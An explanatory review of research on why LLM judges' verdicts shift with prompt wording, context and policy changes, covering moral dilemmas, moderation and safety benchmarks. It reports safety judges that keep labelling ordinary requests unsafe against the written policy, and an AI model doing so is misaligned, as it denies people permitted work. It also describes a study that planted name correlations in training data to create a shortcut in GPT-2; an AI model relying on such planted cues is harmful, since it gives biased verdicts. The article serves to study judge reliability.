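Some changes in context ought to change people's judgments. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) used dilemmas in which someone can keep a moral rule or break it. In one of them, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They added one piece of context at a time. The first version mentions that the killing could prevent further crimes, the second describes the hostages' terrified screams, and the third makes the hostages "your family".

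The study tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas and 132 people on 20 of them. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma. Without added context, people chose to break the rule 56.8 per cent of the time. Mentioning the consequences raised this by 8.3 percentage points, emotional detail by 10.5 and a close relationship by 12.2. The average shifts across the 22 models were about 10 points for consequences, 6 for emotional detail and 5 for a close relationship, counting only the dilemmas with all three versions.

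People's judgments therefore shifted at least as much as the models' overall, but most models reacted most to consequences, while people reacted most to relationships. The ranking among people is uncertain because the survey used only 20 dilemmas and the 95 per cent intervals overlap, running from 4 to 13 points for consequences and from 5 to 19 for relationships. The survey also told people to follow their first intuition, which may have favoured emotion and family over calculation. Most participants were under 35 and from Europe.

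People and a model can shift by similar amounts on average but differ on individual dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer checked whether the dilemmas that moved people most also moved the models most. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation was 0.40 for consequences, 0.20 for emotion and 0.09 for relationships. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the same dilemmas moved both this model and people most.

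These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes. Many people believe that they owe more to their family than to strangers, so a judge that ignored the relationship would be missing something relevant. Mentioning the screams adds little information, because anyone would assume that hostages are frightened. It is closer to framing, and it moved people's judgments by about 10 points. Requiring models to be unmoved by presentation would therefore hold them to a higher standard than people can meet.

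### Unclear texts or unsteady models?

Nakamura and colleagues argue that unstable labels are mostly a sign of unclear texts and rules. Their results on divided texts support this, as does the fact that clarifying one codebook brought both the coders and most of the models closer together. But the experiments with party names and capital letters suggest that models shift more than people do on identical material.

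The first reading explains much of the models' disagreement, but not all of it. On the more reliable tasks, the three coders were unanimous on 565 texts and split on 135. Multiplying these numbers by the rates of disagreement between models gives about 42 for the unanimous texts and 34 for the split ones, so more than half of the models' disagreement was on texts where the coders all agreed. On the less reliable tasks, the figures are 37 and 62. Some of the unanimous texts may also have been unclear, because three people guessing on a yes-or-no question will all agree a quarter of the time. Still, people won't necessarily disagree wherever models do.

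Human raters agree closely on some material. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated answers, and the correlation between any two of them averaged 0.967. If a model judge departs far from ratings like these, ambiguity in the material or variability among the people is unlikely to be the reason.

The two readings are also more compatible than they look, because ambiguity helps to explain which verdicts change but not what changes them. The comment "Somebody should teach that councillor a lesson" is borderline, so a small cue can change the verdict. If that cue is a capital letter, the result is close to arbitrary, but if it is the writer's party, the newspaper will treat one party's borderline comments more harshly than another's. The ambiguity of the comments doesn't excuse that difference.

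### What equal agreement can hide

Suppose an experienced moderator labels 100 comments, of which 20 are in African American English. A second moderator disagrees on ten comments scattered across the set. A model also disagrees on ten, but all ten are harmless comments in African American English that it marks as toxic. Both agree with the first moderator 90 per cent of the time, but the model has wrongly flagged half of the comments in African American English. Average agreement doesn't show this difference, even when it is taken over 14 tasks, and Nakamura and colleagues did not test whether the models' errors were concentrated on particular authors or styles.

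Agreement between models is even weaker evidence, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this with questions about what can be inferred from a sentence. Many people had answered each question, and the paper compared the shares of each answer among these people with the shares in a panel of 32 models. A random sample of $m$ people would estimate the true shares with an average squared error of $J/m$, where $J$ depends on how divided people are. A panel with a squared error of $E$ is therefore as accurate as a random sample of $J/E$ people would be on average.

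By this measure, the 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the set of questions. If the models' errors had been independent, most would have cancelled out. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, since the projected limit for a panel of any size is between 2.4 and 4.0 people.

People and models can share a bias too. In the party-cue experiment, the Freedom Party's name made both the human coders and the models label statements more negatively. A researcher who validated a model against those coders, with the party names left in, would have counted the shared bias as agreement.

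## Why do irrelevant features change the verdict?

A simple model explains many of the flips in these experiments. Suppose a judge gives each comment $i$ an evidence score $s_i$, which is positive if the comment looks like a threat and negative if it doesn't. The prompt adds the same shift $b$ to every score, and the judge answers "yes" when

$$s_i + b > 0.$$

Suppose $b$ is 0 under the newspaper's original instruction and 0.5 under a new wording. Comments with scores between −0.5 and 0 then flip. If the scores are spread evenly from −5 to 5, that is 5 per cent of the verdicts. If they are spread evenly from −1 to 1, it is 25 per cent. The rewording affects the judge equally in both cases, so the flip rate depends on the comments as well as the judge.

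The model predicts that only borderline items flip. It also predicts that one wording can be consistently stricter than another, since a shift of 0.5 can only turn a "no" into a "yes".

### Strictness and discernment

Psychologists have a standard way to separate how strict a judge is from how well it tells two kinds of item apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to chatbots that have to refuse unsafe requests. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a chatbot refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it also refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then

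$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

$d'$ measures discrimination, and $c$ measures the threshold, with lower values meaning more refusals. A chatbot that refuses 80 per cent of unsafe requests and 20 per cent of safe ones has a $d'$ of 1.68 and a $c$ of 0. If a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) only lowers the threshold, the chatbot might refuse 90 per cent of unsafe requests, but it would also refuse 34 per cent of safe ones. As the paper's title states, system prompts mostly shifted the threshold.

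Recent judges show a similar pattern. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, decide whether 600 answers to very hard questions matched the correct ones. The judges were almost equally accurate with a minimal prompt and a detailed one, but the detailed prompt made nine of the ten stricter. Accepted wrong answers made up 81.3 per cent of the judges' errors under the minimal prompt and 52.4 per cent under the detailed one. With accuracy around 96.5 per cent, a typical judge made about 21 errors, so the detailed prompt replaced roughly six wrong acceptances with six wrong rejections.

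*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether temperature changes only a model's decision threshold, and found that it also changed how well the model discriminated between cases.

### Flips in both directions

The newspaper's two instructions for finding toxic comments marked 10 comments each, but only three were the same, so switching from one instruction to the other removed seven comments and added seven. A shared shift can't explain changes in both directions. If the wordings differed only in strictness, the looser one would mark every comment the stricter one did, and two wordings that marked the same number of comments would mark the same ones.

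The model needs another term, $e_i$, for the effect of the new wording on one particular comment:

$$s_i + b + e_i > 0.$$

Suppose the scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1, $b$ is 0, and the rewording raises a random half of the scores by 0.5 and lowers the rest by 0.5. Then 12.5 per cent of the verdicts flip to "yes" and 12.5 per cent to "no". The flip rate is again 25 per cent, but the number of comments marked as toxic stays the same. Random variation between runs also causes flips in both directions.

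Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, offer evidence that a trivial edit can change how much particular words in an item count. They hid words from a model in every combination and recorded how its score for the correct answer changed. For two words, $a$ and $b$, the joint effect is

$$I_{ab} = v(a, b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither}),$$

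where $v$ is the model's score when only the words in brackets are visible. In one example, the question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made the model switch from the right answer, dogs, to a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

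Qin and colleagues applied this method to 50 open models. When a formatting change altered the answer, about half of the strongest joint effects reversed direction. Most of them were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. But the method infers this from the model's outputs on sentences with missing words, which are unlike normal text. It describes the model's behaviour in detail but doesn't identify which parts of the network are responsible.

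### Cues and undecided choices

The claim that borderline items flip most can easily become circular. Vaugrante and Hagendorff defined an item as "ambiguous" if fewer than 90 per cent of their 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort gave the same verdict on it. Changing the prompt's level of detail altered 17.5 per cent of verdicts on these items, compared with 2.5 per cent of all verdicts, but these verdicts were bound to change more often because of how the items were defined. A fair test needs a separate measure of how close an item is to the threshold, such as disagreement among human annotators.

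Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked at how certain the model was when no cue was present. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products. Some prompts suggested an indulgent purchase, for example by saying that the shopper had earned a treat, and others suggested a practical one. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after an indulgent cue as after a practical one. The weakest cue was the payment method, but paying with a gift card rather than from a bank account still raised premium choices by 36 per cent.

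The cues had the largest effect on choices that were nearly undecided without them. In the seven open models whose scores Sun and colleagues examined, the cue also moved the score behind the choice further when the model was undecided. This suggests that the cue did more than add a constant to the score, since a constant would also flip more of the undecided choices but would move every score by the same amount.

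Sun and colleagues, drawing on a theory of human choice, explain that a cue changes whether the model treats a purchase as indulgent or practical. Jam can be either, whereas dish soap is hardly ever indulgent. As this explanation predicts, cues mattered most for products that another model had rated as neither clearly indulgent nor clearly practical. Sun and colleagues also put eight unanswered questions about other products before a question that had no cue. The models chose the premium version 49 per cent of the time when all eight questions suggested practical purchases, and 74 per cent of the time when all eight suggested indulgent ones.

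The evidence was weaker for the rest of the theory, which predicts that people who see a purchase as a treat will care less about price and more about quality. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Sun and colleagues observed only behaviour, so they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same choices. Unlike in moderation, some of the cues in shopping are relevant, because someone who wants a treat may well prefer the better jam.

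In the same way, a party's name might lead a judge to read the comment about the councillor as a threat instead of ordinary political talk.

### Words that went with labels in training

Training is the most obvious source of such associations, and it is where the Wikipedia classifier learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity. Researchers can test this explanation directly by planting a correlation in the training data and checking whether the model uses it.

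In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. They first inserted one actor's name into some of the positive training reviews and another's into some of the negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3 per cent of the training reviews. The table shows the model's accuracy on new reviews.

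| Review | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

When names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review containing a name that had been paired with the opposite label in training. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when names appeared in only 0.1 per cent of the reviews and each name appeared with its usual label only 80 per cent of the time.

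Eshuijs and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words to later positions in the text. A few heads in the last layers focused on the planted names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. With these heads switched off, misleading names reduced accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original names hardly changed. Nearly all of the remaining loss came from negative reviews containing the "positive" actor.

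A model doesn't necessarily use every correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when "never" was present. To find out which of ten such patterns the classifiers relied on, they had GPT-4o remove each pattern from a sample of sentence pairs without changing the relationship between the sentences. This changed BERT's predictions in the expected direction for nine of the ten patterns, but RoBERTa's for only six, although both had learned from the same examples. In a similar test on classifiers of positive and negative reviews, none of the correlated patterns mattered.

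This explanation remains an inference for the large models now used as judges. GPT-4o labels a statement more negatively when the Freedom Party's name is attached, plausibly because the party and hostility to immigration often appear together in the model's training text. But outside researchers can't test this by retraining GPT-4o without those texts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also infers from models' answers that sensitivity to paraphrase comes partly from surface patterns learned in training.

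### A preference for certain answer words

A model can favour an answer before it has seen the item. Leaving the item blank is one way to detect this. Suppose the newspaper's judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 when the prompt contains no comment. For a real comment, it gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4. Dividing each probability by its value for the blank prompt gives 0.86 for "yes" and 1.33 for "no", so the corrected verdict is "no".

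This correction, called *calibration*, estimates the shift $b$ and subtracts it. If different wordings make a model favour different answer words, calibration should bring its verdicts closer together. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested it on five small open models, each before and after training to follow instructions. Calibration generally raised accuracy and reduced the variation between wordings, which is good evidence that preferences for answer words caused part of that variation.

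Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt worked slightly better and more consistently than calibration. Combining the two brought little further gain, so they probably corrected much the same problem. Calibration applies the same correction to every item, so it can't remove flips that go in different directions on different items. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, so the evidence about commercial judges comes from experiments that change the order or names of the options, such as those on acquiescence.

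### Instructions that leave the threshold open

Pecher and colleagues mainly studied how much prompt sensitivity comes from vague prompts. They compared ten minimal prompts, which gave no proper instruction, with ten that described the task and listed the possible labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points among the minimal prompts but only 2 to 3 points among the detailed ones.

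Low label probabilities help explain this. After a minimal prompt for sorting texts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the label words probabilities between about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$. Other words were far more likely to come next because the prompt contained no instruction to answer with a label. The scoring method still picked the more likely of the two labels, so tiny differences in probability could decide the result.

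Full prompts did not always help. On a set of news articles, they did worse than minimal prompts with every model, and some of the untrained versions gave less consistent judgments. Few people would now give a judge a prompt with no instruction, so these results explain more about early studies than about *Prompt Lottery*, whose prompts all stated a task.

Vagueness about where to draw the line is more relevant to current judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences on different scales, and compared the ratings with those of people. On a scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, probably because 0 suggests "neutral". A judge that gives a harmless sentence 0 instead of −3 has in effect given it 4 out of 7. Describing each point on the scale in the prompt reduced the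 problem. Switching scales changed the toxicity ratings by 0.19 points on average, but by only 0.07 when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded.

This tests the cause directly, because the researchers changed the instructions and kept the sentences and models the same. In an experiment by Errica and colleagues, adding one sentence about dates stabilized many unstable labels, which supports the same explanation. But detailed instructions can also change the threshold, as when they made the same ten models stricter about answers to hard questions. They make a judge steadier only if every version of the prompt sets the same threshold.

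### Competing tasks inside the model

A vague prompt can also leave it unclear which task the model should do. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside 13 models doing simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or naming a country's capital. Given the same input words, Llama 3.1 8B could be four times as accurate with one prompt as with another.

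Some attention heads produce output that, when converted into words, describes the task. For "The antonym of push is", one head's output corresponds to words such as "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73 per cent of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or only examples. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer of these heads, and less strongly.

Yang and colleagues tested whether this weak activity caused the errors by amplifying the heads' average activity under successful prompts and inserting it into the model while it processed failing prompts. This repaired some of the failures. In another test, amplifying the heads for "Python" made a model complete JavaScript programs in Python 90 per cent of the time.

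Ambiguous prompts activated the wrong task. One prompt, meant to ask for a product's maker, gave the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea". The second example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. The model then answered "America" for a car made by Dodge. Prompts with ambiguous examples like this one activated the heads for "country" more strongly, and those for "maker" less strongly, than prompts with clear examples.

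Competition between tasks could explain why verdicts flip in both directions. Suppose one wording of the newspaper's instruction makes the judge look mainly for rude language, and another makes it look for hostility towards a person. With the first wording, the judge would mark a friendly comment full of swearing as toxic but not a polite insult. The second wording would reverse both verdicts, even if the judge marked the same number of comments overall. This is a conjecture about judges, because Yang and colleagues studied tasks that can be named in a word or two, and toxicity is harder to define. Even on those simple tasks, the share of performance the heads accounted for ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

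### Do paraphrases drift apart?

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a more general mechanism. A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers and transforms it layer by layer. If $\Delta h$ is the difference between the lists for two paraphrases, and $g$ measures how strongly the answer's log probability responds to small changes in the list, then approximately

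$$|\Delta \log p| \le \lVert g \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

If the lists for two paraphrases are close enough, the model's answers must therefore be similar. But in Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the lists grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. On this view, language models are sensitive to wording because they don't group paraphrases together.

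The argument has gaps. A high upper limit allows the answers to differ widely but doesn't make them do so. The lists also tend to contain larger numbers in later layers, which increases the distance between them even if they point in similar directions. Liu and Chu tested the mechanism by forcing the distance to zero at one layer, and sensitivity fell. But making two internal states the same will almost certainly make the answers more alike, whatever caused the states to differ.

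Wording can also interfere after a model has reached the right answer internally. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, 8, 8, 10 and 10 to five versions of a counting instruction. The correct answer was 10. Under the wording that led to 14, the leading candidate was still 10 shortly before the end of the network. This result comes from one small model on one task.

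### Training that rewards agreement or caution

Developers first train chatbots on large amounts of text, then train them to give answers people like and avoid harmful ones. This second stage could plausibly make a model acting as a judge too ready to agree or to call something unsafe. Lin lists agreeableness from such training among the mechanisms that can distort psychological tests of language models. Sun and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions and infer what users want may make them more responsive to cues. Neither Lin nor Sun and colleagues tested these explanations.

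Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten judges. On 124 items that nearly all judge set-ups classified the same way, the three OpenAI models erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Training may have made some models more cautious than others. But another Gemini model had written all the answers, so Flash may have favoured text from a related model.

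Comparing a model before and after this stage of training would be more informative. Qin and colleagues made this comparison for formatting changes and found that nearly all the trained versions were less sensitive than the originals. Training could still make a model more cautious, though. It could teach the model to ignore capital letters and also make it stricter, which would reduce the item-by-item changes $e_i$ while moving the threshold for every item. To test the caution explanation, researchers would have to vary only the reward for caution and then measure the threshold.

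### Do size and reasoning help?

In Qin and colleagues' experiment, larger models were less sensitive to formatting than smaller ones from the same series. The least sensitive of the 50 models, Qwen 2.5 72B, still scored 1.27 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their components, were more sensitive than ordinary models, even when the active components were of similar size. This may be because a change of format sends the same question through different components.

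Larger models did not consistently respond less to the shopping cues. The two largest of four Qwen 3 models responded less than the two smaller ones, but Gemma 3 27B responded about three times as strongly as Gemma 3 4B. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also responded more on average than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. These results don't necessarily conflict with those on formatting, because a more capable model may be better both at ignoring capital letters and at noticing that a shopper wants a treat. The second ability is a fault only if the cue shouldn't affect the model's judgment.

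Reasoning before answering did not reliably weaken the effect of the cues either. Sun and colleagues ran the four Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the effect did not fall, and it rose significantly in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. A model that reasons can use a cue as a premise, so more reasoning may strengthen the cue's influence.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that switching between low and medium reasoning effort changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points and leniency by 2.3, neither of which was statistically significant. But the switch changed 2 per cent of all verdicts and 13.5 per cent of those on ambiguous items, with about as many changes in each direction. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs. All ten judges reasoned at both settings, so the experiment didn't test what happens when they answer immediately.

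## What happens to safety scores and moderation decisions?

AI companies and researchers often measure a chatbot's safety by sending it harmful requests and having a judge decide which answers are harmful. The percentage judged harmful is the chatbot's *harmful rate*. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much this rate depends on the judge's prompt.

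In Zhang's study, six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used test that covers cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation, copyright and other subjects. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled every answer with each of 12 prompts. Zhang changed only the judge's prompt, whereas Eiras and colleagues had restyled the answers.

Half of the prompts told the judge to split an answer into claims and assess each one, and the other half asked for a single assessment against a rubric. Half of the prompts in each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of these four types. All 12 prompts define a harmful answer as one with specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. The table shows the harmful rate, in per cent, for DeepSeek V3, one of the six models.

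| Type of prompt | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Single rubric, expert persona | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Single rubric, no persona | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

The share of answers that DeepSeek judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, though the answers were the same each time. Rewording changed that share by up to 20.1 percentage points within one type of prompt. In the last row, the second wording begins "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness" and the third "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content". The rate was nearly twice as high with the third wording, which few people would expect.

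Zhang ran each prompt only once, so the study doesn't measure how often verdicts change between identical runs. Noise is still unlikely to explain a change of 20 points, because random flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out. For the rate to change that much, about 80 more of the 400 verdicts had to move one way than the other.

The third wording produced the highest rate in all four types, for every model except MiniMax M2. Zhang suggests that its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", may have made the judge stricter than a "senior AI safety evaluator" did. But the third wording was also the strictest where there was no persona, so the cause may be the rest of the message to the judge, which Zhang describes but doesn't print. Zhang doesn't report checking whether the three wordings mean the same thing.

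The other models' rates moved less in points, but often more in proportion:

| Model | Lowest rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Largest change within one type (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

If a company refused to use any model with a harmful rate above 10 per cent, Kimi K2.5 would pass under six of the twelve prompts and fail under the rest.

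### Copyright and harassment

Most of this variation came from copyright requests. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for 9.9 of the about 12 points by which the overall rate varied for all six models together.

The definition of harm in the prompts may explain why. "Actionable information" fits instructions for making a weapon, but the prompts don't specify whether a paraphrased page of a novel counts, so small differences in wording may have been enough to change the judge's decision. This would be the same kind of gap that Errica and colleagues found when their codebook didn't say that a date is a number.

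Results for harassment requests did not vary at all, because the judge never labeled any answer to them harmful. This is weak evidence of stability, since the models may have refused all 25 requests, leaving the judge no difficult decisions.

The category figures are approximate. They imply an average harmful rate of about 9 per cent, but the six models' rates average 12 per cent.

### Which rankings survived?

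DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe of the six models under all 12 prompts, and the rankings were fairly similar overall. Zhang compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.89, which means that the rankings from two prompts differed, on average, in the order of less than one of the 15 pairs of models.

Those differences matter when two models are similarly safe. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under nine prompts, safer under two, and equally safe under one. Zhang also drew 1,000 random samples of the requests. In 84 per cent of them, at least two prompts led to different rankings of GLM-5 and Sonnet.

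Only DeepSeek's last place in the safety ranking is secure. Zhang also describes MiniMax's first place as stable, but the paper's figures don't support this, because MiniMax and GPT-4.1 changed places between prompts in 51.5 per cent of the samples.

A second experiment divided the prompts among three judges, and GLM-5 received all those with the third wording. It was more lenient than Sonnet on these prompts, with an average harmful rate of 14.2 per cent against Sonnet's 17.0 per cent in the main experiment. GLM-5 appeared to be the strictest of the three judges only when compared with judges that had rated other prompts.

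The study can't show which prompt is right, because nobody labelled the answers by hand. At 13.3 per cent the judge may have missed harmful answers, and at 37.5 per cent it may have flagged harmless ones. Averaging over the prompts would give a steadier number, but it will be too high if most of the prompts are too strict. Zhang concludes only that safety benchmarks are under-specified, not that they are wrong.

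### When the rule changes and the verdict doesn't

Judges can also fail in the opposite way, by applying their own standard of harm even when the policy changes. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges for this failure, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety judgments.

The researchers' standard policy covered five categories: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. It classed neutral information as safe in every category except child sexual abuse. One altered policy classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of the five categories as unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm. People had already labelled each request by category and severity, so the researchers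 could work out the correct verdict under every policy.

On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the altered policies should have changed over 15 per cent of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5 per cent on average. Their balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe requests equally and would be 50 per cent if they guessed, fell from 67 per cent under the standard policy to 58 and 54 per cent under the altered ones.

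Removing the policy hardly affected accuracy under the standard definition. A developer who checks a judge against human labels could therefore miss that it doesn't use the policy, as long as the policy resembles what the judge learned in training.

The judges could generally follow unfamiliar rules. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them correctly classified over 95 per cent of texts about sports and other harmless subjects. They also made some use of new facts. Explaining recent slang in the prompt raised their average F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They struggled mainly when a rule contradicted what they had learned about safety. Under the ball-sports rule, the Claude models and two others still labelled as unsafe at least 15 per cent of ordinary requests in a set that never mentioned sport.

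Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" and removed every reference to safety, but kept the same rules. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies. Accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons but fell from 68 to 49 per cent in one, so some of the extra changes were mistakes.

These results may not hold for the newest models, and the judges had to answer without giving reasons. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most responsive to a new policy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least.

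### How one judge can fail in both ways

The threshold model of a judge helps reconcile these findings. Suppose the judge gives a request for self-harm information an evidence score of +4, because training taught it to treat the subject as dangerous. A new policy that permits such requests lowers the score by 1, to +3. This is still well above zero, so the verdict remains "unsafe". A paraphrase of a novel has a score of only +0.2, so a trivial rewording that lowers it by 0.5, half the effect of the policy, is enough to flip the verdict.

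On this account, a judge should follow a new rule more readily when the cases are borderline. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) offers some support. The judges in the study read records of what AI agents had done and decided whether the behaviour was safe under a written policy. The researchers deliberately included many cases that people had labelled differently under strict and lenient standards.

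The researchers rewrote the policy in ways that kept its meaning, for example by using synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite matched the original on six points, including its scope and exceptions. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The table gives percentages of verdicts, and the middle column subtracts the flips on identical reruns.

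| Judge | Flips on identical reruns | Extra flips from equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

When the strict policy was replaced with the lenient one, 516 verdicts flipped, and 515 of them went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. The judges therefore responded to the change in policy, but this doesn't show that they changed the right number of verdicts. Among the rewrites that kept the policy's meaning, moving the exceptions changed the most verdicts for three of the five judges. It flipped 9.1 per cent of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond those expected to flip from noise.

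In Weng and colleagues' tests, the meaningful change affected every judge several times as much as the meaningless changes did. This contradicts their conclusion that judges react to both with comparable strength. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the test, equivalent rewrites had no measurable effect beyond noise.

Alloula and colleagues also found that three rewordings of their prompt left most judges' accuracy about the same. Accuracy doesn't change when flips cancel out, but a shift like the one in Zhang's experiment would probably have changed it. Alloula's policy defined what counts as severe in each category and didn't cover copyright, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

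### Policies written as prompts

These weaknesses matter more as written policies become part of the software that enforces them. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard treats policy writing as a kind of prompt design. It recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict, and sending ambiguous cases to a person. It also suggests that moderation teams test alternative definitions on live traffic.

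In March, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies, written as prompts, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. The company says that even experienced teams struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to inconsistent enforcement.

Policy length is a practical difficulty. OpenAI's guide recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 English words, although the model can handle much longer ones. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. The guide suggests splitting long policies by category and compressing each part. But compressing a policy means rewording it and leaving things out, so someone has to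 check that the short version still leads to the same decisions.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it explained that it often launches a new product with strict rules for its internal safety model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The same content can therefore also get a different verdict a month later because the rules have changed, sometimes for good reason.

Meta is moving much of its moderation to language models. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that the company was testing enforcement tools built on them. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times, the models have replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta aims to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

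### Tests on hate speech, misinformation and ordinary posts

In one of the most realistic tests so far, Majumdar and colleagues labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and gave several models four versions of the platform's policy, from a bare list of labels to the full text with its reasons and detailed rules. Between 95 and 96 per cent of a model's verdicts stayed the same across the versions, but the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged.

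Because harmful posts are rare, a change of prompt can remove many of a model's flags while leaving most of its verdicts the same. People judged only 2.7 per cent of a random sample of posts unsafe. If a model flags 8 per cent of posts under one prompt and 4 per cent under another, 96 per cent of its verdicts can stay the same while half of the flags disappear. Here, replacing the bare labels with the full policy was an improvement, since the bare labels had led to far too many flags. Even with the full policy, only 55 per cent of the posts flagged by the best model, Gemini 3.5, were unsafe, and it missed a third of the unsafe ones.

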